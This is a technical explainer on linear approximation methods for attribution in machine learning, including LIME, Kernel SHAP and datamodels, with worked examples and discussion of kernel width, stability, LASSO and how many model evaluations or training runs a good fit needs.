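# Linear approximation methods for attribution in large models: LIME, datamodels and the number of evaluations they need

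## How a linear model is fitted to a large model's behaviour

Attribution in machine learning means tracing a model's output back to the things that produced it, such as the words of a prompt, the patches of an image or the examples in a training set. In linear approximation methods, a researcher removes a random selection of those things, records the output, repeats this many times and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each thing's weight is its attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both LIME (2016), which works on the features of a single input, and datamodels (2022), which work on the training set, in this family. The general technique of replacing an unmanageable function with a simple one is older than both and is called surrogate modelling.

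### From masks to weights

The researcher first chooses the units that each trial can keep or remove, and decides how coarse to make them. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's answer back to the text that accompanies the question. It mostly uses sentences as units, though single words or whole documents would also work. For images, a common unit is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels, because a photograph has far too many pixels to give each one its own weight.

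For d units, a mask v is a list of d zeros and ones, where 1 means a unit is kept and 0 means it is removed. The researcher draws masks at random, either by tossing a fair coin for each unit or by picking subsets of a fixed size, such as half the training set. An evaluation is one measurement of the model's output under one mask.

The researcher must also define what it means to remove a unit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence, and note that they could have replaced it with a placeholder. Captum's *Lime*, an implementation for the PyTorch library, sets a removed superpixel to a baseline value such as black. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts more than twenty methods by how they remove units, which output they observe and how they summarise the results. Linear approximation determines only how the results are summarised, so two linear attributions of the same prediction can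 disagree just because one researcher blacked out the superpixels and another blurred them.

The output has to be a single number, preferably an unbounded one, because a weighted sum is unbounded. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the probability p that the model gives its original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) work with image classifiers and record the margin, which is the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for any wrong class.

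What remains is to find the surrogate, the simple function that predicts the output from the mask:

g(v) = w·v + b = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here b is the predicted output with every unit removed, and wᵢ is the change in the predicted output from adding unit i. The linear assumption is that this change is the same whichever other units are present.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a prompt contains three sentences, the output is the log-odds of some answer, and four evaluations give these results:

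| Sentences kept | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| none | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |

The last row gives b = −1. Subtracting it from the other outputs leaves w₁ + w₂ = 5, w₁ + w₃ = 2 and w₂ + w₃ = −1. Adding these three equations counts every weight twice, so the weights sum to 3, and subtracting each pair's sum from 3 gives w₁ = 4, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = −2. Sentence 1 strongly favours the answer, sentence 2 favours it slightly, and sentence 3 counts against it. The overlaps between masks were enough to separate these effects, even though no trial kept a sentence on its own. For the full prompt, which is not among the four trials, the surrogate predicts −1 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 2.

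### What one evaluation costs

When the units are parts of the input, each evaluation is one forward pass of the finished model on the altered input. When the units are training examples, each evaluation requires a training run. The finished model's parameters already reflect every example, so the researcher has to train a new model on only the kept examples and then measure it.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, which holds 50,000 labelled pictures. With heavily optimised code, each run took 17 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and all the runs together took about 59 processor-days. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed an answer from Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using 32 forward passes. Training a model of that size from scratch 32 times would take far more compute.

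One advantage of training runs is that the same runs can be used to fit many surrogates, whereas forward passes on a masked prompt are useful only for that prompt. Ilyas and colleagues measured every classifier on all 10,000 test pictures and 50,000 training pictures, which gave them 60,000 surrogates from one pool of runs.

Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same subset produce somewhat different models. But a finished language model gives a fixed answer the same probability each time under the same mask. Attribution to training data is therefore affected by noise that is mostly absent from attribution to inputs.

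### Least squares and LASSO

Real outputs rarely fit a weighted sum exactly, so the researcher looks for the closest fit. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the average squared gap between prediction and output as small as possible. With m evaluations, where yᵢ is the output under mask vᵢ, it solves

minimise over w and b: (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·vᵢ − b)²

(LIME also counts some evaluations more heavily than others, according to how close the altered input stays to the original.)

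Each evaluation gives one equation. The example had four unknowns, a weight for each of the three sentences and a constant, so it needed four rows. In general, d units need at least d + 1 evaluations, with masks varied enough that no equation follows from the rest. With fewer, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. For example, without the bottom row of the table, the weights 4, 1, −2 with b = −1 and the weights 3, 0, −3 with b = 1 both match all the outputs. Both have zero squared error, so least squares doesn't determine which to use.

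LASSO supplies a reason by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

minimise over w and b: (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·vᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty, and many weights end up at exactly zero. Among sets of weights that fit equally well, LASSO picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For the three-row table and a very small λ, that set is 3, 0 and −3, with a sum of 6 compared with 7 for the true weights, so LASSO gives the wrong weights here. LASSO relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few units have a sizeable effect, but all three sentences in the example have one. If the true weights had been 3, 0 and −3, three evaluations would have been enough to find the four unknowns.

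Whether LASSO reduces the number of evaluations thus depends on the model and the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. In news summaries and question answering, the count was often small even when the context was long. For one of their examples, which has 98 sentences, least squares would need 99 evaluations, but LASSO gave a close fit from 32. When sparsity holds, the number of evaluations needed depends mainly on how many units matter and only weakly on the total number of units.

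The penalty can help even when evaluations are plentiful. Each datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, so 300,000 runs are enough to give least squares a unique solution. Yet Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to 300,000 runs without a penalty made worse predictions for new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen one. Without the penalty, chance differences between runs distort tens of thousands of weights that should be near zero. But LASSO also shrinks the weights it keeps, and too large a λ erases real effects. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each picture by checking predictions against runs kept out of the fit.

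### Approximation error and estimation error

A fitted surrogate can be wrong for two reasons, and only one of them yields to more evaluations.

Approximation error is the error of the best possible linear surrogate. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the output is 1 if the prompt contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to all four masks gives each sentence a weight of 0.5 and sets b to 0.25. It predicts 1.25 with both sentences present and 0.25 with neither, instead of 1 and 0. More evaluations cannot reduce this error, because the fit already uses every mask. The error arises because the two sentences have an interaction, which means that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

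Estimation error is the distance between that best linear surrogate and the one the researcher fitted, and it comes from too few or too noisy evaluations. If noise had changed the bottom output in the table from −1 to 0, the same algebra would have given weights of 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5. This single error would distort all three weights, yet the surrogate would still fit the four rows perfectly. Researchers therefore need to test a surrogate on masks they did not use to fit it.

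With training runs the noise itself adds to the error. Write f(v) for the expected output under mask v, averaged over the randomness of training, g* for the best linear surrogate and ĝ for the fitted one. The average squared error in predicting a new run is then

noise variance + E[(f − g*)²] + E[(g* − ĝ)²]

where E is the average over random masks. The middle term is approximation error and the last is estimation error. No predictor of any form can get below the noise variance, and Ilyas and colleagues plot it as a floor beneath their error curve.

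### Scoring a surrogate: R² and LDS

Faithfulness, or R², is the share of the variance in the output, over random masks, that the surrogate predicts:

R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. The best linear fit to the two redundant sentences has an R² of two thirds.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example, using models fine-tuned on subsets of a collection of factual associations. On new subsets, a linear datamodel reached an R² of 0.579, while a surrogate that allows interactions, fitted to the same observations, reached 0.668. Some of the linear model's shortfall is therefore probably approximation error. Neither surrogate predicted the remaining third of the variance, and R² alone cannot show how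 much of it is due to more complicated interactions, estimation error or noise.

Randomness in training can greatly lower R². In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) divided the variance due to training randomness by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. If this ratio is r, even a perfect surrogate has an R² of only 1/(1 + r) against single training runs, or about 0.23 for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

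R² also needs predictions on the same scale as the output, and many attribution methods produce only relative scores. To compare such methods Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For each of m random masks, the researcher adds up the attributions τᵢ of the kept units, then computes the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between these sums and the true outputs:

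LDS = Spearman correlation of { τ·v₁, …, τ·v_m } with { f(v₁), …, f(v_m) }

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to compute the score, whereas fitting an accurate datamodel may take tens or hundreds of thousands.

A high LDS is good evidence that the attributions, added together, predict which random removals will raise the output and which will lower it. The test is causal because the outputs come from real removals, and it does not depend on whether the top-ranked units look plausible to a human. However, LDS does not measure whether the attributions' magnitudes are correct. In the three-sentence example, attributions of 40, 10 and −20 have the same perfect LDS as 4, 1 and −2.

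The LDS is also of little use for judging combinations of training data. Heidari and colleagues describe four groups of training data where success requires at least one group from the first pair and at least one from the second. The groups have identical roles, so a fair attribution gives each of them ¼, and any two sum to ½. Of the six possible subsets of two groups, however, four succeed and two fail. Because the sums are the same for all six, the LDS is undefined on subsets of this size, even though the attributions contain no error. *GRASP* (2026) similarly argues that adding up scores as if examples were independent is brittle when the training data contain duplicates and clusters of examples from the same domain. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) rejects LDS altogether for a set of face photographs. Features such as eyeglasses appear in over half the pictures, so many examples remain when half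 the data is removed, and the output may change sharply only after many more are removed.

Low scores can also be misleading. Vary and colleagues show that when a researcher averages R runs per subset, noise divides the measured correlation by √(1 + r/R). The formula is for ordinary correlation, but the ranked version behaved much the same in their tests. With five runs per subset, a common choice, perfect attributions would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but 0.98 on QNLI, so comparing raw LDS values across datasets is unsafe. Using few subsets also biases the score. After correcting for this bias, Vary and colleagues needed only 32 subsets to match the accuracy of 96.

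Even this is too many training runs for the largest models. *LoRIF* (2026) calls LDS intractable at that scale and proposes the tail-patch score, which takes less compute and checks whether a method's top-ranked training examples are influential. The two scores rise together across most of the methods it compares. The main exception is a method based on similarity between the model's internal representations. This agreement was found in models small enough to retrain, and nobody has the budget to check directly whether it extends to frontier models.

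## LIME: explaining one prediction from perturbed inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near the input. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a model too complicated for one linear formula may still be close to linear in a small neighbourhood.

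The neighbourhood matters because a feature's effect can differ from one input to another. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) applies LIME to a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old, but only 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. A single linear surrogate for all patients would have to give age the same weight for both.

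### The algorithm

LIME explains a prediction in terms of units that a person can understand. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for text and superpixels for images, regardless of the features the model itself uses. To make each sample, the algorithm chooses a random number of units to keep, selects that many at random, and deletes or greys out the rest. It then records the model's probability for the class being explained on each of the N samples.

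Each sample gets a weight from a proximity kernel, a function that falls as the altered input z moves away from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A small σ gives significant weight only to samples very close to the original, while a large σ weights all samples about equally.

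The surrogate g is the model that solves

minimise over g: Σᵢ π(zᵢ) (f(zᵢ) − g(vᵢ))² + Ω(g)

where vᵢ is the mask behind the altered input zᵢ and Ω is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit: Ω is zero if g has at most K nonzero weights and infinite if it has more, so the reader always gets a short list. Finding the best K units exactly would mean comparing every possible set of that size. Their shortcut, K-LASSO, uses LASSO to select K units, discards LASSO's weights and refits those K units by least squares. The refit undoes the shrinkage that LASSO causes.

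Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by training logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review. With N = 15,000 perturbed samples and K = 10 features per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

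A second test used a deliberately bad classifier, trained to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw the superpixels that LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The models in both tests depend on a few readable units, which suits a sparse linear surrogate best.

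### Running times and default settings

An explanation takes N evaluations and one small regression, regardless of the size of the model's training set. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network with about 23 million parameters, took around ten minutes. With a commercial language model, each sample is also a paid request.

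The LIME software library departs from the paper in ways that affect its explanations. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the library handles tables of numbers. The library cuts each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles and counts a feature as kept if the sample's value falls in the same bin as the original's. The final fit is ridge regression, which adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the squared error and so shrinks the weights without setting any to zero. Visani and colleagues give the default λ as 1.

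In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) give the standard kernel width for tabular data as 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75d. The first is more plausible, because the Euclidean distance between two masks is at most √d, so a width of 0.75d would give nearly full weight to every sample when d is large. Even at 0.75√d the neighbourhood is wide. By the kernel formula above, a sample with half its units removed has 41% of the weight of the original input, and one with all its units removed has 17%.

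### How kernel width changes the answer

Visani and colleagues illustrate the effect of kernel width with the curve y = x sin x + 10. The curve has a slope of 3.54 at x = 7.5, peaks near x = 8 and then falls.

Suppose LIME spreads unlimited samples evenly along the line and weights them with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation s, which equals σ/√2 in the formula above. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that with Gaussian samples the fitted slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. They also prove that this equals the curve's average slope over the neighbourhood. For this curve it works out to

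slope = e^(−s²/2) [(1 − s²) sin x + x cos x]

which at x = 7.5 gives:

| Kernel standard deviation s | Fitted slope | R² in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.51 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The narrowest kernel makes x look very important. The widest makes it look irrelevant because the fall after the peak cancels the rise before it. These slopes are already calculated for unlimited samples, so drawing more would not reduce the difference between them.

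Visani and colleagues ran LIME on a fitted version of this curve and found that narrowing the kernel raised R² but reduced agreement between repeated runs. The user of their method chooses an acceptable R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. The search on this curve used 60 separate runs of LIME for one input. It could use far fewer evaluations, because the kernel only reweights outputs that the model has already produced. One set of samples can be refitted at many widths with no new evaluations.

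Nobody has found a generally correct kernel width. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion. Explanations are most sensitive to the width near a decision boundary, where the predictions are often the ones a user most wants explained. In a two-feature example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), LIME's attributions deep inside a class were about the same at widths 1 and 2, but they differed significantly close to the boundary.

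### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with different weights

Kernel SHAP is a method for estimating Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, taken over every order in which the units could arrive. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that Kernel SHAP solves LIME's regression with no penalty and with a different kernel:

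π(v) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

Here k is the number of units that the mask keeps and C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k.

LIME's kernel gives masks steadily less weight as they remove more units. Kernel SHAP gives high weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, and low weight to those in between. With 20 units, a mask that keeps 1 or 19 of them has a weight of 0.05, and one that keeps 10 has a weight of about one millionth. The formula gives the full and empty masks infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both, and the attributions add up to the model's output on the full mask minus its output on the empty mask.

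The attributions for the two redundant sentences from the previous section, either of which is enough for an output of 1, depend heavily on the kernel. Kernel SHAP gives each sentence 0.5. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives each about 0, because deleting one sentence while the other remains changes nothing. At a width of 0.75√2, LIME gives each 0.29. All three fits use the same four evaluations. Kernel SHAP divides the credit for the answer between the sentences, while LIME with a narrow kernel estimates the effect of a small deletion. Users need to know which of these they want.

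### Why two runs rank features differently

LIME draws its samples at random, so a second run on the same input can rank the features differently. Tan and colleagues ran it twice on one image, with 16,384 samples each time. The Jaccard index of the two feature sets, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in either, was below 0.4.

They trace the disagreement to the kernel weights. In the image version of LIME that they analyse, each superpixel is removed with probability 1/2, D is the Euclidean distance between masks and σ has its default value of 0.25. With 20 superpixels, a typical mask removes ten and has a kernel weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A mask that removes only one has a kernel weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about one random mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two. The weighted squared errors are therefore tiny compared with the ridge penalty, which pushes every coefficient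 towards zero and leaves their order to chance.

More samples would eventually solve this, since their total weight grows while the penalty stays the same. But with these numbers, LIME would need roughly 500 billion samples before the total weight of the masks with one missing superpixel equaled a penalty of 1.

The problem is much milder under other settings. With cosine distance and the same σ, a mask that removes half the superpixels has a weight of about 0.25 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. The original paper's sampling scheme also picks the number of kept units at random, so with 20 units, about one sample in ten would have at most one unit missing. Instability this extreme therefore comes from a particular combination of settings and isn't inherent to local linear surrogates.

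Tan and colleagues solve this by building the kernel into the sampling. Their version keeps each unit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. It converges to the same attributions as LIME, and they prove that it converges exponentially faster when the fit includes a penalty. The probability of keeping a unit is 0.73 at σ = 1 but 0.9999999 at the default width of σ = 0.25. Nearly every sample would then be the unaltered image, so the default width would have to change too.

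Chugh and colleagues measured how often LIME's top five features change from run to run, using 500 samples per run on four tabular and two image datasets. The average Jaccard index was between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so a second run typically replaces about one of the five. Tan and colleagues' sampling was more stable than LIME on ImageNet photographs (0.92 against 0.70) but less stable on the other five datasets.

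LIME looks almost perfectly stable by other measures. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between repeated linear explanations on each of eight tables. The two results are compatible because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights, whereas a top-five list changes whenever two features with similar weights swap places at the bottom of it. Instability therefore matters less to someone who needs only the one or two dominant features than to someone who relies on the full ranking.

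### How many samples are enough

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified variant that they call C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to continuous features and weights all samples equally, with no bins and no penalty. Suppose the model's output always lies between −1 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights are within ε of their limit if

n ≥ C · d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

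where σ² is now the variance of the noise, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and C is an unspecified constant. The number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features, and halving a small ε quadruples it. The size of the model does not appear in the formula. A bigger model makes each evaluation more expensive, but under these assumptions it does not by itself require more of them.

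Because C is unspecified, users cannot use the bound to choose between 500 samples and 50,000. Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples in their experiments than their theory suggests. For small neural networks on datasets with 2 to 15 features, about 100 samples were enough for C-LIME to agree closely with SmoothGrad, a gradient-averaging method with the same limit. Convergence was also faster with less noise, although the bound goes to infinity as σ² goes to zero. It was slower for a network with 86% accuracy than for a better-trained one with 96%. These networks had ten nodes per hidden layer, so the result is weak evidence that 100 samples would be enough for large models with hundreds of units.

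### Choosing more informative samples

LIME draws its samples without regard to what earlier ones have already established. EAGLE, the method that Chugh and colleagues propose, chooses samples that should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. It begins with ten random samples and fits a Bayesian linear regression, which produces the weights along with a matrix V that describes how uncertain they still are. It then generates 1,000 candidates and gives each one a score:

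score(z) = π(z) · zᵀVz

The first factor is larger for candidates near the original input, and the second is larger for candidates that involve combinations of features whose effects are still uncertain. EAGLE evaluates the ten highest-scoring candidates, updates V and repeats until it has used its budget of 500 evaluations.

V depends on the samples EAGLE has selected and their kernel weights, but not on the model's outputs. EAGLE could therefore select all 500 samples before running the model, and a user with enough hardware could evaluate them all in parallel.

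Chugh and colleagues prove that EAGLE gets within ν of the true weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of evaluations of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / (κν²)

κ measures how well the samples cover every direction in the space of features. The authors describe this as linear growth in d, but κ also depends on d. The theorem limits each sample vector to a length of 1, which means κ can be at most 1/d, so for a fixed ν the bound grows at least as fast as d². The theorem also assumes that the model really is linear apart from independent random noise. It covers estimation error and has nothing to tell a user about approximation error.

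The baseline is BayesLIME, an earlier method that also fits a Bayesian regression but ignores distance from the input when it selects a sample. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 evaluations to match BayesLIME's D-efficiency at 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. This is not surprising, because D-efficiency measures how far the uncertainty in V has shrunk, which is close to what EAGLE optimises. The consistency of signs and rankings across runs is a more informative measure. EAGLE matched BayesLIME's consistency at 500 evaluations with 60 to 240, which is 52% to 88% fewer, although it did not do so on every input.

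EAGLE was also more stable than ordinary LIME with the same number of samples on all six datasets, with top-five Jaccard scores between 0.78 and 0.86. But EAGLE takes longer because it has to select its samples. On COMPAS, a table of criminal records, it took 8.16 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.11. Each extra sample takes LIME about 0.2 milliseconds, so in 8 seconds it could draw around 40,000 samples instead of 500. For a model as fast as this random forest, drawing more random samples may well be the better choice. EAGLE makes more sense when the model takes seconds per prediction.

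### Errors that more samples do not remove

Even a perfectly linear model can get a misleading explanation from LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the version for tables, using a model f(x) = a·x + b, Gaussian samples and no penalty. The distance between the fitted weights and their limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their expression for the limit can be rearranged as

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

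with both averages taken under the kernel weights. Some of this is reassuring, because a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero and every other weight is proportional to the true coefficient aⱼ. But the factor in brackets differs between features and changes with the kernel width.

Garreau and von Luxburg give an example with ten features in which the model, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, uses only two. Both matter equally, but with a kernel width of 1, LIME's weights for them converge to 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the weight on x₂ becomes zero because the average value of x₂ is then the same inside and outside its bin. A user would wrongly conclude that the model ignores x₂, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

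The surrogate's prediction for the original input can also stay wrong because of the bins. Every point in the same bins as the input has the same mask, all ones, so the surrogate gives them all the same prediction. In the limit, that prediction is the model's output at the average point of those bins. The original input is rarely at that point, so an error remains unless the differences across features happen to cancel. C-LIME has no bins, and its formula recovers 10 and −10 exactly, so a representation different from the library's can remove this error.

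When the model is nonlinear, the obvious alternative to a linear surrogate is a more flexible one. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree, which they build by fitting an ordinary decision tree to the weighted samples and rewriting it as a small neural network. They replace the tree's yes-or-no splits with smooth curves and adjust all the splits together by gradient descent. They compared this surrogate with a linear one on eight tabular datasets, explaining the same kind of neural network each time.

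On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave nearly identical explanations across repeated runs (stability of 0.999) but fit the model poorly (R² of 0.297). The neural decision tree reached an R² of 0.960 and an ordinary decision tree reached 0.890, so the linear surrogate probably scored low because of curvature or interactions in the model. Agreement between runs, which most of the stability research measures, is therefore not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

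More flexible surrogates do not always fit better than linear ones. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.865, against 0.713 for the neural decision tree, perhaps because the tree had more parameters to estimate. On Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, the neural decision tree raised R² from 0.243 to 0.577, but stability fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Instead of a single weight per unit, the user also has to interpret a set of rules or a gradient that changes from point to point.

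A surrogate cannot explain a prediction if its input units don't capture what the classifier responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain that label, because the tone is spread over the whole picture. A linear surrogate can also fit badly, so they suggest estimating its faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the user the result with the explanation. Holding back some of these samples for the test requires no extra evaluations, and an R² of 0.297 would be a clear reason not to rely on the weights.

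## Datamodels: predicting a classifier's output from its training set

A datamodel is a linear surrogate whose units are training examples. It approximates how a classifier's output on a fixed input changes with the training set, whereas LIME alters the input to a fixed model. Removing a unit is simpler than in LIME because a training picture can be left out entirely, while a greyed-out superpixel is still a grey patch that the classifier has to process.

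Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million small image classifiers to test whether a weighted sum over the training examples can predict the result of training. A datamodel predicts the average result over many training runs, so it cannot explain why one network misclassified a hard image and another, trained on the same images, did not.

### How the fit is made

Ilyas and colleagues pick a test image to explain and a fraction α. They draw random subsets that each contain exactly that fraction of the training set, train a network from scratch on each subset, and record its margin on the test image. They then use LASSO to fit one weight per training image, plus a constant.

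One pool of networks can serve every test picture because only the recording step depends on the picture. The networks can be deleted once they have produced their margins. For the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks trained on half the data, the masks and margins that Ilyas and colleagues released take up 49 gigabytes.

A datamodel can also explain the classifier's output on a picture from the training set. A network trained on a picture usually classifies it correctly for that reason alone, so the datamodel is fit only to runs that left the picture out. At α = 0.5, this discards half the runs.

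The regression was also a serious computing problem. At α = 0.5 the table of masks has 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns, about 60 gigabytes, and standard LASSO software either ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. An existing solver for graphics processors took several hours per datamodel. Even at two hours each, 60,000 datamodels would have taken 5,000 processor-days, about 85 times as long as training the networks. Ilyas and colleagues wrote a solver that fits the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass, which is possible because they share the same masks. For each picture, the solver tries 100 values of the penalty λ, compares them on 50,000 networks kept out of the fit, and refits on the full pool with the best value.

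### Why they recorded the margin

The margin is a more useful output to record than whether the network classified the picture correctly. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, either every network was right or every network was wrong, so a regression on correctness would have no variation to explain. The margin also preserves the network's confidence, which a yes-or-no output discards, and it responds to changes in the training data more nearly linearly than a probability does.

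Ilyas and colleagues chose among the candidates with a statistical check. They trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested, for each picture, whether the 200 outputs followed a normal distribution, the condition under which least squares works best. The test rejected normality on almost every picture for correctness, the probability of the correct class and the cross-entropy loss. For the margin, the results were consistent with normality. They describe the check as a heuristic, neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit.

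A separate comparison gives more direct evidence. It begins with the simplest possible estimate of a training picture's effect, which is the average output of the networks that trained on it minus the average output of those that did not. With endless networks and α = 0.5, this difference is proportional to the weight that ordinary least squares would find. Ilyas and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time:

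| Estimator | Networks | Output | Rank correlation with new runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correct or not | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correct or not | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The correlations are averages over the 10,000 test pictures. They somewhat exaggerate the benefit of the margin, because the rows do not all predict the same output and a yes-or-no output is harder to correlate with. The AUC in the last column does not have this problem. It is the chance that the surrogate scores a network that classified the picture correctly above one that did not, and guessing gets 0.5. By this measure, weights fitted to margins predicted correctness better than weights fitted to correctness itself.

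### Networks trained and processor time

The second dataset was a version of Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, such as port or arena. It has 21,404 training images, 3,138 test images and 62 categories, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10 categories. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were ResNet-9 networks, and the FMoW classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which are larger but from the same family.

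| α | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW networks | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | n/a |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

The same networks reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on FMoW when trained on all the data. The FMoW figures are low partly because Ilyas and colleagues started from random parameters instead of a network already trained on other photographs, so that only the FMoW images could influence the result.

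An image's weight comes from comparing runs that include it with runs that do not, and the smaller of these two groups limits the precision. The number of networks trained at each α keeps the size of that group constant within each dataset. For CIFAR-10, each image is present in a tenth of the 1,500,000 runs at α = 0.1 and absent from a quarter of the 600,000 runs at α = 0.75, so the smaller group has 150,000 runs in both cases. The other two rows give the same number. For FMoW, the smaller group has 75,000 runs at every α.

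A machine with eight A100s trains about 40,000 CIFAR-10 networks a day at α = 0.5, so it could finish that pool's 59 processor-days of work in about 7.5 days. If training time is proportional to subset size, the pools at α = 0.1 and 0.2 each took about the same processor time, because their runs were shorter but more numerous, and the pool at α = 0.75 took three times as much. The total for CIFAR-10 is roughly 350 A100-days.

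This takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible for an academic laboratory only because the networks are tiny. If each network took one hour to train instead of 17 seconds, the 59 days would become 34 years. TRAK and other gradient-based methods exist largely to avoid training so many networks.

### Error against the number of networks

Ilyas and colleagues examined how many networks a good fit needs by plotting the average squared error of the CIFAR-10 datamodels on new subsets against m, the number of networks in the fit, with the noise floor drawn beneath the curve. The error levelled off only with far more networks than earlier studies of influence in neural networks had used, which was typically fewer than the number of training examples.

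The penalty made an even larger difference than m did, since the unpenalised fit to 300,000 networks lost to a well-tuned LASSO on 10,000. A standard approximation for least squares shows why the unpenalised fit did so badly. With d weights and m runs, the extra error on new data is about

(variance the fit cannot explain) × d / (m − d)

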